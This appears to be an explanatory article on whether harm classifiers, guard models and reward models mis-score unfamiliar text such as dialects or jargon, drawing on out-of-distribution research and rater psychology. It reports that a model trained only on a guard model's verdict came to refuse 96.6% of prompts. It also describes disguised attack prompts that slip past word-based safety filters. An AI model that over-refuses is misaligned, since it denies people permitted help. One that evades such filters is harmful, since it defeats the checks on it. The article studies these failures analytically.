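# Do harm classifiers and reward models mistake the unfamiliar for the dangerous?

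## What would it mean for a risk score to depend on unfamiliarity?

AI developers use other AI systems to score text. A harm classifier estimates how likely a text is to be harmful, and companies use it to screen what people type into a chatbot and what the chatbot writes back. A reward model estimates how good a response is, and developers use its scores to train the chatbot. Both kinds of model learn from labelled examples, but they are also used on text that looks nothing like those examples, such as a regional dialect, a language with little written material online, or a chemist's shorthand. If text scores worse merely because it is unfamiliar, people who have done nothing wrong are penalized, and the chatbot may learn to avoid kinds of text its trainers happened not to collect. Whether this happens is hard to establish because several other causes produce the same pattern of scores.

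### Two kinds of learned score

A harm classifier returns a probability between 0 and 1, the risk score. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, built the best-known older classifier, Perspective API, to rate online comments for toxicity. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) counts a comment as toxic if it is rude or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a conversation. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day, but much later work has used its scores. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) counted 29 papers that used them to filter language models' training data and 61 that used them to evaluate language models.

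A guard model is a harm classifier, built on a language model, that screens the prompts going into an AI system or the responses coming out. In *Llama Guard*, an early example from Meta, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to begin its output with "safe" or "unsafe", and took the risk score from the probability of that first word. In their illustration, a user asks a safe question about how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant's suggestion to steal one from the zoo falls under criminal planning.

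A system usually turns the score into a decision with a threshold, blocking text that scores above it and letting the rest through. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the system flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful texts that it fails to flag. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a design for a fast prompt filter, compares thresholds of 0.03 and 0.50; the lower one blocks more prompts but raises more false alarms. Some guard models offer a coarser control. The one in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, has a middle label, "controversial", which a strict mode treats as unsafe and a loose mode treats as safe.

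The effect of unfamiliar wording on whether a prompt is blocked depends on the threshold. Suppose odd wording raises a harmless prompt's score from 0.01 to 0.04. The prompt would then be blocked at a threshold of 0.03 but still allowed at 0.50. A count of false positives can therefore hide a real change in the scores or make a tiny one look large.

Reward models work differently, because their training data consist of comparisons. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a scoring function r so that the chosen response tends to get the higher number, using a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

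P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers A. Training adjusts r to maximize the probability of the choices people made. The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 102 and 101 also give 73%. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a raw reward as an absolute measurement.

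A low reward is therefore not equivalent to a high risk score, partly because rewards have no zero point but mainly because most reward models learn from preferences that mix helpfulness, style and harmlessness. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which presents a family of reasoning models, treats the reward as a proxy for the "quality" of a response, which covers much more than safety. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains that if most of the preferred responses in the data happen to be detailed or polite, a reward model may favour detail and politeness everywhere, even where they are irrelevant. A harmless answer can therefore lose reward for being terse.

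A low reward for an unfamiliar response is not by itself evidence that the reward model has mistaken the response for something dangerous, because harmless text can also get a low reward. Refusals are the clearest example. In one of the Qwen team's training recipes, every refusal gets a reward of −5 or lower, even though a refusal is about as harmless as text gets. How a refusal scores also depends on what the reward model was trained for. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) gives an example in which a reward model trained only on harmlessness scores a refusal above an informative answer, because it treats a request about email as a privacy violation. Reward models trained on helpfulness, or on both goals, score the informative answer higher.

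### What counts as unfamiliar

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines test data as out-of-distribution (OOD) when the joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y differs from the one in training. It distinguishes covariate shift, where the inputs change but the rule linking them to labels, P(Y|X), stays the same, from semantic shift, where that rule changes. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) similarly distinguishes a text's background features, such as style, from semantic features that are relevant to the label.

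The worry about unfamiliarity concerns covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answers don't. For a classifier trained on standard English, a request in Scots for a soup recipe is an example, since it is as harmless as the same request in standard English. When an everyday word has recently become a slur, the shift is semantic, and a classifier that gets it wrong has missed a change in the right answer.

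OOD describes a body of data, whereas novelty is the degree to which a single input differs from the training data, by a stated measure. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, include inputs in sparse parts of the training set as well as those far outside it, so "novel" can mean rare as well as absent. One common measure is surprise, the average negative log-probability that a language model gives each token (a word or word fragment) in the text.

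Anyone claiming that an input is novel also has to say which training data they are comparing it with. A guard model has two sets, the enormous general corpus used to train the underlying language model and a much smaller set of labelled safety examples. Llama Guard's labelled set held 13,997 prompts and responses, a quarter of them reserved for testing. A shipping contract might be ordinary in the general corpus but unlike anything in the safety set.

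The question is whether the score changes with novelty among texts of equal true harm. Let s be the score, H true harm and N novelty. If the average of s, given H, still varies with N, and novelty causes that variation, we call it a novelty effect. Exam designers face a similar problem. When one group does worse on a question, the gap may simply reflect a difference in ability, but the question is suspect when equally able people from two groups do differently on it. Here true harm plays the part of ability, with the added difficulty that we can observe it only through the judgement of a human or machine.

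### Four explanations for one pattern

Suppose that in an audit, familiar texts average a risk score of 0.1 and unfamiliar ones 0.3. A true novelty effect would explain the gap. The model has little relevant training data for the unfamiliar input but must still output a score, and that score is higher than it would be for the same content in familiar form. One candidate mechanism is reversion to the base rate, in which the output drifts towards the share of harmful examples in the training set. If distance from the training data causes the higher scores, the kind of unfamiliarity should hardly matter. Middle English, tax law and Welsh proverbs should all show the effect when they are equally far from that data.

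A spurious association gives the same audit result for nearly the opposite reason. The model has seen the feature in training, but disproportionately in harmful examples. In the 1.8 million online comments that Borkan and colleagues had people label, 8% of all comments were toxic, compared with 28% of those that mentioned homosexuality. A classifier trained on data with that imbalance gains accuracy by treating the word "gay" as a warning sign, and harmless comments containing it score too high because the model has seen too few harmless examples of it. Developers can counter this directly, as the Qwen team did by pairing unsafe prompts with safe ones of the same form, such as "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake", so that their guard model would not learn to treat the word "make" as a danger sign.

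The error may also come from the raters. If the people who label the training data rate a dialect as crude or a joke as hostile because they do not know it, the labels are wrong, and a model that learns them accurately will repeat the mistake. The dialect is then unfamiliar to the raters but not necessarily to the model, which could have seen a million examples of it and still score it as harmful. More examples labeled by the same raters would only reinforce the error. This explanation is also the hardest to rule out, because an audit that relies on similar raters to determine "true harm" will not detect the error.

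Finally, the scores might be right. Novelty and harm can go together, since people who want to get past a filter have good reason to write in ways that are unfamiliar to it. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) also point out in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that the words that carry harm change faster than what those words do. If more of the unfamiliar texts in the audit really are harmful, a good classifier should give them a higher average score. Comparing texts of equal harm removes this explanation, at least in its simple form.

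If the harmful prompts in a training set are full of broken spacing and invented words because attackers wrote them that way, a classifier can use oddness as evidence of harm, and doing so may make it more accurate on average. But it will also give a higher score to a harmless poem with broken spacing. Whether to call this a novelty effect depends on whether the poem scores high because it resembles the attackers' prompts or because it differs from everything else, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

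### Two forms the effect could take

If there is a true novelty effect, it could be additive, raising the risk score of every unfamiliar text, whether harmful or harmless. Or it could be a compression, moving the scores of unfamiliar texts towards some middle value, so that harmless texts score higher and harmful ones score lower. Borkan and colleagues describe the corresponding patterns for groups of texts as a "score shift" and "low subgroup separability".

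In a hypothetical example, the additive effect raises every unfamiliar text's score by 0.20, while compression halves the distance between each score and 0.40.

| Text | Familiar | Unfamiliar, additive | Unfamiliar, compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Harmful | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

With a threshold of 0.20, both forms get the harmless text flagged, so their results look very similar in a test that uses only harmless texts. With a threshold of 0.60, the additive form causes no errors, while the compression lets the harmful text through. A test set therefore needs harmful examples as well as harmless dialect or jargon to tell the two forms apart. The middle value also matters, because if scores drifted towards 0.05 instead of 0.40, unfamiliar harmless text would score slightly lower than familiar text, and the practical problem would be missed harm.

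Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model's predicted preference between two responses depends only on the gap between their rewards. If an unfamiliar prompt lowers both rewards by the same amount, the predicted preference doesn't change. An additive penalty can therefore change the ranking only when one response is less familiar than the other, as when an answer in dialect is compared with the same answer in standard English. Compression shrinks the gap, which weakens the signal but keeps the ranking the same. For example, halving a gap of 2 lowers the predicted preference for the higher-scoring response from 88% to 73%.

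### Who bears the cost

The two forms would harm speakers of less common language varieties differently. An additive effect would silence them more often than others. The common complaint that toxicity classifiers over-flag African American English looks like this effect, whatever its cause. Compression would silence them and also leave them less protected, because abuse written in their own variety would score too low. Sabadin and colleagues argue that over-flagging and under-protection tend to affect the same communities, and that treating one alone can worsen the other, because a system made less sensitive to avoid over-flagging a dialect's speakers also catches less of the abuse aimed at them.

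Specialists use vocabulary that is rare in general text and, in some fields, close to dangerous material. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it sent queries on some topics to a less capable model and acknowledged that these safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company started with a very broad biology classifier to avoid delaying the release. Because Anthropic chose that breadth, the case is not evidence of a novelty effect. But the rate could still have been far higher among working biologists, and a novelty effect would concentrate errors on specialists in much the same way.

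The consequences reach furthest when the score is used in training. A filter that removes unfamiliar text from a training corpus makes that text even less familiar to the next model. A reward that falls with novelty pushes the chatbot towards familiar phrasing, whether or not anyone wanted that, because training favours whatever scores well. The Qwen team saw how closely a model can follow its reward when they trained a small model with a guard model's verdict as the only reward. Its refusal rate on a test set of mostly harmful prompts rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. With a reward that also counted helpfulness and penalised refusals, the rate was 5.3%, and an independent guard model still rated 98.1% of the responses safe.

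## What does a trained network output for inputs unlike its training data?

A classifier returns a number for every input, even one that resembles nothing in its training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs become less like the training data, the outputs of many networks drift towards one fixed value, which is close to the best guess anyone could make without seeing the input. Many researchers had assumed that these outputs would be erratic and often overconfident.

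### The best constant guess

Someone who must forecast rain from a windowless room, in a city where it rains on 30% of days, does best by saying "30%" every day. The same idea applies to any model. If the training labels are y₁ to y_N, and L is the loss (the penalty that training reduces), the best constant guess is the value c that minimizes

(1/N) × Σ L(c, yᵢ)

For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the best constant guess c is the mix of labels in the training set. For a harm classifier, this is the base rate, or the share of training examples labelled harmful. For a network that predicts a quantity and is trained with squared error, c is the average of the training values. Kang and colleagues also trained networks to predict a quantity together with a margin of error, for which the best constant guess is the average with a wide margin. The predicted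 margins grew on unfamiliar inputs, so the outputs were not simply shrinking towards zero.

They tested the idea on eight datasets with these three losses. Some shifts were artificial, such as blurring photographs of faces, and others were natural, such as moving from photographs of objects to sketches of them, or from one group of Amazon reviewers to another. To measure novelty, they trained a separate, simple model to tell the training examples from the test examples. The OOD score was this model's average confidence that test examples came from the test set. It is 0.5 when the two sets look identical and 1 when the model separates them perfectly. Across image and text models, the higher the OOD score, the closer the outputs came to the best constant guess.

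Only one of the eight datasets was text, though, and none concerned harm. For the text dataset, the researchers kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the classifier got wrong, to make the shift larger. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection, rather than the unfamiliar reviewers, could explain some of the apparent drift.

### How the signal fades

A network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases that is the same for every input, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result.

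After training, the weight matrices respond mainly to the few directions in which the training examples lie. An unfamiliar input produces a vector that lies partly outside those directions, and multiplying it by the matrix mostly removes the outside part. The next layer receives a weaker signal and weakens it further. By the last few layers, little of the input's signal remains, so the biases largely determine the output.

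Kang and colleagues checked each step in image classifiers by rotating handwritten digits and adding noise to small photographs. As the distortion increased, the internal vectors overlapped less with the main directions of the weights, and the signal in the later layers shrank. When they set the signal in a late layer to zero, leaving only the biases to determine the output, the result was close to the best constant guess. The signal also shrank in a larger photograph classifier, and in small networks with and without the normalization layers that keep internal signals to a standard scale.

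The reason the biases should encode the base rate is less certain. For a simplified network with one bias at the end, Kang and colleagues proved that the bias depends only on the labels of the training examples nearest the decision boundary. The bias matches the best constant guess if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set, which might not be true of a harm dataset. If most borderline prompts are harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process, the bias would lean towards "harmless".

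### A worked example

Two hypothetical harm classifiers both give familiar harmless text a score of 0.02 and familiar harmful text 0.98. Harmful text made up half of one classifier's training set and 8% of the other's, the same as the toxic share of the online comments that Borkan and colleagues had people label.

A classifier adds up its evidence as log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), before it outputs a probability p. Harmless text that scores 0.02 has log-odds of −3.89. Suppose the bias contributes the log-odds of the base rate and the signal contributes the rest. With a base rate of 50%, the bias is 0, so the signal is −3.89. With a base rate of 8%, the bias is −2.44 and the signal is −1.45. The table shows the risk scores as the signal fades.

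| Signal remaining | Harmless text, 50% base rate | Harmful text, 50% base rate | Harmless text, 8% base rate | Harmful text, 8% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Two thirds | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.86 |
| One third | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Reversion to the base rate thus compresses scores toward that rate from above and below. With a threshold of 0.20, the classifier trained on balanced data starts to flag harmless text once two thirds of the signal is gone. The other classifier never flags harmless text, but it eventually lets harmful text through. Which error occurs depends on whether the base rate is above or below the threshold.

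The mechanism makes classifiers treat unfamiliar text as average for the training set. In some training sets the average text is quite dangerous, so classifiers trained on them treat unfamiliar text as dangerous too, but this does not hold for classifiers in general.

### When networks are confidently wrong

The older view rests partly on a theorem about networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that when almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, the probability such a network assigns to its top class approaches 1. The network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input. As the input is scaled up, it eventually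 stays in one region, where the gap between the top class's score and the others grows without limit.

Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until a classifier was 99.9% confident in its prediction. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the median scaling factor was only 1.5.

Hein and colleagues note, however, that their theorem does not directly apply to real images, because pixel values have a maximum and cannot grow without limit. In their tests on real images, a classifier trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle had an average confidence of 95% on test images of those kinds, 80% on photographs of house numbers and 74% on photographs of classrooms. Confidence moved in the direction that Kang and colleagues describe, but stayed far above the 10% that an even split over ten classes would give.

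*Exactness at Inference* (2026) attributes the difference between the two findings to the kind of network. Networks with few inputs, no normalization and an unbounded numerical output tend to diverge, while networks with many inputs, normalization layers and probabilities as outputs tend to settle on a constant. Outputting probabilities cannot explain much of the difference for classifiers, since Hein and colleagues' networks also did so and their outputs still went to 1. Normalization matters more. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that a single normalization layer in an infinitely wide network limits how large the expected output can get, however far the input is from the training data. In their tests on simple curves, ordinary networks continued the last trend in the data indefinitely, whereas networks with one such layer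 levelled off.

The language models behind guard models use normalization throughout. They also receive text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so their input can't be scaled up the way an image can be made ten times brighter. The mechanism that Hein and colleagues describe is therefore mostly unable to make them overconfident. But even if the output is capped, the risk score can be far from the base rate. With log-odds capped at 5, for example, it can still reach 0.99.

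Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. When they altered digits to fool a classifier, the internal signal grew and the outputs moved away from the best constant guess, perhaps because the attack had aligned the images with the weights. The other exception was a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. Blurring the faces moved its outputs toward the best constant guess, as usual, but adding noise raised the predicted ages. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to use uneven skin texture as a sign of wrinkles.

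The speckled faces are a warning for anyone studying harm classifiers, because an unfamiliar input produces a weaker signal only if it lacks the features the network responds to. Strange spelling can be one of those features if attackers' prompts often contain it.

### Do language models fall back on a default?

A language model's basic task is to predict the next token, and its best constant guess is simply how often each token occurs in the training data. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found that language models fall back on these frequencies when the preceding text tells them little. In four model families, ranging from 0.4 billion to 405 billion parameters, they located a single direction in the output layer that encodes the token frequencies. The prediction then splits into two parts:

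P(token | context) ∝ P(token)^λ × (evidence from the context)

The exponent λ measures how much the model relies on token frequencies. At 0 the frequencies have no influence, and at 1 they have their full weight. Across 200 passages from Wikipedia, λ started high and fell as the text went on. When the researchers shuffled the tokens of each passage, λ stayed high. When they joined two unrelated articles, it jumped at the join and then fell again. Earlier, *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) had found that less confident predictions lay closer to the token frequencies.

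This is the closest parallel to Kang and colleagues' result in large language models, but it concerns how informative the context is, and an unfamiliar text can be informative. The reliance also generally weakens as models get larger. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, λ fell below zero, so the model lowered the scores of common tokens.

The fading-signal account needs some revision here too. Language models typically rescale their last internal vector to a standard length just before the output, so a weak signal cannot show up simply as a short vector. Liu and colleagues describe the vector turning towards the frequency direction instead. Other measurements inside the models give mixed results. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, found that harder inputs concentrate the last layer's activity in fewer dimensions, but their measure ignores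 the overall size of the signal, and most of their tests varied difficulty more than novelty. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that a small model trained on children's stories without typos activated more of its internal features when typos were added. These studies show that novelty changes the signal, but not that it generally makes the signal fainter.

Language models also clearly favor some categories over others when none of them fits. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which four models had to sort descriptions of symptoms, such as those of migraines, into six categories that didn't include the right one. The uncertainty in the models' raw probabilities was between 1.0 and 2.1 bits, compared with 2.58 bits for an even split.

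### Which default would a guard model have?

The second round of a guard model's training, on the labelled safety examples, is called fine-tuning. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that the default a model drifts toward after fine-tuning reflects the labels of the fine-tuning examples that were unfamiliar to it after its first round of training, rather than the whole fine-tuning set.

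Their explanation is that the first round gives the model features it can use to learn the correct answers for familiar examples. It lacks those features for unfamiliar examples, so the easiest way to reduce the loss is to learn which answers such examples usually have. To test this, they fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. Its predictions on unfamiliar test questions approached an even split. When they fine-tuned another copy on data in which the unfamiliar questions all had B or C as the answer, its predictions on unfamiliar test questions moved towards half B and half C.

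A further experiment, on trivia questions, isolates the cause. When the researchers labelled the unfamiliar training questions "I don't know", the model gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. This pattern did not appear when they put the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions.

For a guard model, then, the relevant number may be the share of harmful examples among the strange ones. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) lists how many prompts of each kind are in the training portion of WildGuardMix, an open dataset for training and testing guard models. Its counts add up to 48,783 standalone prompts, about 51% of them harmful. The share ranges from 22% of the prompts taken from older, human-written safety datasets to 77% of the plainly worded synthetic ones. Like the full set, prompts disguised with tricks that people use to get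 past safeguards are almost evenly split, with 11,289 harmful and 11,411 harmless.

If the disguised prompts are the unfamiliar ones, a guard model trained on this data should drift towards a harm probability of about 0.5 by either measure. That is far above the expected rate of harm in ordinary use, though developers can partly correct the mismatch through calibration. The disguised prompts are evenly split between harmful and harmless because Rao and colleagues deliberately wrote harmless prompts in the style of attacks. If the only strange prompts in a dataset came from attackers, a model trained on it would default to a probability close to 1 for strange text, even if harmful prompts made up a small share of the whole dataset. These are inferences from the experiments on question answering, which did not include harm classifiers.

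The same dataset would also give different defaults for different tasks. Most of its responses come in pairs, with one refusing the prompt and the other complying. If only compliance with a harmful prompt counts as a harmful response, roughly 28% of the responses are harmful. A guard model's scores might then drift towards 0.5 for unfamiliar prompts and towards 0.3 for unfamiliar responses.

Some safety classifiers give unfamiliar inputs confident scores rather than scores near the middle of the scale. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) compares classifiers that score a text by its words with neural networks. On a test set containing 3,196 attacks of unfamiliar kinds, the word-based classifiers confidently labeled 72.2% of the attacks benign. Words absent from the training data carried almost no weight, so the attacks' unusual vocabulary barely affected the scores. This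 is the compression one would expect with a low middle value. The neural networks varied widely. Mamba-130M caught 97.5% of the malicious prompts, while DeBERTa's overall score implies that it missed about half. The test set had only 100 harmless prompts, too few to show much about false alarms.

### Why a reward model's default is a tie

A reward model's best constant guess makes every comparison a tie. A model that ignores its input gives both responses in a pair the same reward, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts a 50% preference for each, and the loss on every pair is ln 2, or about 0.69.

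A reward model's loss depends only on differences between rewards, so every value of the constant c gives the same loss. The comparisons therefore don't determine what reward the model should give when it has no information.

Suppose that c is 0 and that familiar responses get rewards from −2 to 2. If an unfamiliar response loses half its signal, an excellent one falls from 2 to 1 and ranks below a familiar response that deserves 1.5. A terrible one rises from −2 to −1 and ranks above a familiar response that deserves −1.5. The reward model would therefore underrate good unfamiliar responses and overrate bad ones. If c were below almost all the familiar rewards, novelty would lower nearly all scores, and if c were above them, it would raise nearly all scores. These are inferences from the formula and the behaviour of other networks, not experimental results.

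*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compared a reward model's preferences with those of a second model that stood in for human judgement. Over three training runs, the two models agreed on 72–76% of pairs when the responses resembled the reward model's training data, and on 58–62% when they did not. Random choice would give 50%. Agreement could have dropped because the reward model gave unfamiliar responses scores that were closer together, which made it easier for other errors to reverse their order. But those errors could also have caused the drop without the scores moving closer together, and the agreement rates alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

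Reward models that learn from absolute scores have a default output for unfamiliar inputs, which depends on the labels of the unfamiliar examples in their training data. Kang and colleagues (2024) trained models to give 1 to correct answers and 0 to incorrect ones. When all the unfamiliar training examples were correct, the models drifted towards 1 on unfamiliar inputs. When all were incorrect, they drifted towards 0.

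The same study shows that the drift can also favor unfamiliar texts. The researchers trained a reward model to score the factual accuracy of biographies and plot summaries, using texts written by a more knowledgeable model, GPT-3.5. Some of these training texts had high scores for facts the reward model could not check, and it then greatly overrated unfamiliar texts. The researchers trained a second reward model on texts written by the Llama 2 model it was built on. In those texts, unfamiliar topics mostly came with errors and low scores, and the second reward model did not overrate unfamiliar texts. When the researchers used each reward model to train a writer of plot summaries, 54% of the facts in its output were true with the first and 80% with the second.

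## Do human raters mark down what is unfamiliar to them?

On unfamiliar inputs, a network tends towards a default output that depends on its training labels, many of which come from people. If raters mark down unfamiliar text, the bias is in the data before any model is trained. Psychologists have long studied whether people treat unfamiliar things as dangerous, but mostly with technologies, food additives and fairground rides. Research on people who rate text is newer, and its best evidence is about ratings of helpfulness.

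### Unfamiliar hazards

In *Rating the Risks* (1979), the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked experts and three groups of lay people, including students and members of the League of Women Voters, to judge the riskiness of 30 activities and technologies. Participants also rated each hazard on nine characteristics, such as how familiar, voluntary and dreaded it was. The nine ratings were so strongly correlated that two underlying dimensions could represent them. In later work Slovic called the two main dimensions of perceived risk "dread risk" and "unknown risk". People see a risk as unknown when it seems new, hard to observe, poorly understood and slow to cause harm.

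Unfamiliarity is therefore one of the main ways people distinguish hazards, but this doesn't show that they think unfamiliar hazards are riskier. Ratings of dread and lethality, together with each group's own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, predicted the students' and League members' risk judgements almost perfectly, which left little for unfamiliarity to explain. Both groups ranked nuclear power riskiest and found it unfamiliar, but they also dreaded it and thought it deadly and uncontrollable. It is hard to separate the effects of these qualities in real hazards.

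### Hard-to-pronounce names

In *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Must Be Risky*, Song and Schwarz (2009) invented food additives so that raters would know nothing about them. All the names had 12 letters, but five were easy to pronounce, such as Magnalroxate, and five were hard, such as Hnegripitrom. Twenty students rated how harmful each additive seemed on a scale from 1 to 7, and the hard names averaged 4.12, against 3.70 for the easy ones. In a second study, with 15 students, the averages were 4.76 and 3.68. These students also thought the additives with hard names were newer, and perceived novelty statistically accounted for part of the difference in perceived harm.

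In a third study, 35 students rated fairground rides with easy or hard names. Some of them were looking for excitement and others wanted to avoid feeling sick. The rides with hard names seemed both riskier (4.35 against 3.02) and more adventurous (4.04 against 3.06). This fits an effect of novelty better than one of unpleasantness, which should have made the rides sound less exciting.

Two later studies that repeated the result reused the same additive names, and a third used only four names. *If It's Difficult to Pronounce, It Might Not Be Risky*, by Bahnik and Vranka, therefore tested dozens of new names, made by altering the names of real medicines, alongside Song and Schwarz's originals. Bahnik's thesis gives the details. In one study, 572 people online judged how harmful the substances sounded. In another, 186 people in a Czech laboratory judged harmfulness, and about half of them also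 judged novelty. The table shows how much the average rating rose for each one-point increase in pronunciation difficulty.

| Rating | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, online study | 0.48 | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Harmfulness, laboratory study | 0.15 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Novelty, laboratory study | 0.23 | 0.20 |

Original and new names differed significantly in their effect on how harmful substances seemed only when the researchers combined the two studies. The last row is the most relevant here because hard new names made substances seem newer but no more harmful.

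A final study used 206 ride names and 950 people. Rides with hard-to-pronounce names again seemed riskier, but those names were also longer, and pronunciation made no difference once the analysis accounted for length. In Song and Schwarz's ride study, all three hard names were also longer than all three easy ones.

These studies give little support to a general rule that people find unfamiliar things dangerous. They also show a risk in testing raters or classifiers with only a handful of sentences in a dialect. Adding participants makes the averages for those sentences more precise, but it can't show whether other sentences would give the same result.

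Familiarity can even be a sign of danger. When Bahnik and Vranka asked people directly, most expected medicines with familiar names to be safer, but poisons, prisoners and serial killers with familiar names to be more dangerous. Their experiments did not reliably show this reversal. The idea still applies to text, because a rater who recognizes a coded slur will see harm that a rater who doesn't know it will miss.

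### Who rates dialect as offensive?

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) studied who finds which posts toxic. In the first study, 641 Americans rated 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts were in African American English (AAE), five contained swear words and five were anti-Black. In the second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters for each post. The researchers also measured the raters' attitudes, including racist beliefs, traditionalism and "language purism", the belief that there is one correct way to use English.

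They had expected white raters to find the AAE posts more toxic than Black raters did, but in the first study the two groups' offensiveness ratings did not differ significantly. Raters with more racist beliefs did rate the AAE posts as more racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, so these beliefs accounted for less than 1% of the variation. For the anti-Black posts the correlation was −0.57, so people with racist beliefs were much less likely to see racism in them. In the second study, where AAE posts could also contain vulgar words, conservative raters found them somewhat more offensive and more racist. Language purism had no significant association with the ratings of AAE posts in either study.

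None of these traits measures familiarity. Some Black Americans do not speak African American English, and many other people read it every day on social media. An earlier experiment, described by Sabadin and colleagues, comes closer to testing familiarity. Telling raters a tweet's likely dialect made them less likely to label it offensive.

Sap and colleagues also ran what they call a pilot study, looking for signs of the raters' attitudes in a finished classifier, Perspective API. On the AAE posts, its scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of language purists than with those of other raters, by 0.14. The classifier may have learned from people with similar views, or it may respond to the same words for some other reason.

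Raters may be better at judging posts about their own group. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, had 828 Americans rate 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Asian people. Half of the ratings for each post came from members of the group it was about. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts, and outsiders more often saw toxicity where members did not. But for posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that members recognized. Raters who lack inside knowledge can therefore underrate harm as well as overrate it.

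The posts were machine-written statements about minorities, so the study did not test unfamiliar dialect. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that the outsiders' higher ratings may reflect heightened sensitivity in the United States to prejudice against certain groups. An outsider anxious not to miss an insult could rate a post too harshly even while fully understanding it.

Differences between groups of raters can also be hard to tell from differences between individuals. *Who and What?* (2026) reanalysed a dataset of offensiveness ratings with a statistical model that gives every rater a personal baseline, so that one harsh rater does not make a whole group look harsh. No effect of the raters' characteristics remained in this analysis. Most of the remaining effects came from features of the text, such as hateful or vulgar words.

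### Studies that ask about familiarity

Some recent projects have asked raters how well they know the language they are rating. In *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, 76% of raters said they were at least confident that they understood such slang, and 85% used it at least occasionally. These raters also marked which sentences were harmful. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) recorded whether raters spoke AAE and how familiar they were with its written and social-media forms. But those raters judged whether translations kept the meaning of tweets and sounded natural, not whether the tweets were harmful.

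To find out whether unfamiliarity itself raises harm ratings, researchers would need people with different levels of familiarity to rate the same harmless texts, ideally after teaching some of them the dialect or slang. The study should also include harmful texts, because unfamiliarity might make it harder for raters to tell mild harm from severe harm. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025), the ratings of people aged 18 to 24 tracked differences in severity most closely, which hints at this effect. The paper connects the result with an earlier suggestion that young people know online slang and styles of attack best. If that is the reason, unfamiliarity would push ratings towards the middle of the scale. But age is only a rough proxy for knowledge of slang.

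Familiarity with the speaker can also affect how people judge a remark. *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!* (2025) found that young people were less likely to consider a remark toxic if it came from someone they knew. A rater who sees only the text cannot take this into account.

Choosing raters who know the language does not settle every label either. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), members of the communities that certain slurs target judged posts containing those slurs. They agreed most on whether a post was derogatory. When asked which of two kinds of reclaimed use a post showed, if either, they agreed unanimously on only 3–7% of posts, and for almost all of those they chose neither. Some raters said the posts gave too little context to tell what the writer meant.

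### Typicality bias in helpfulness ratings

For reward models there is a direct estimate of how raters respond to unusual text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people who compare responses favour the more typical one, a tendency they call typicality bias. They describe the reward for response y to prompt x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

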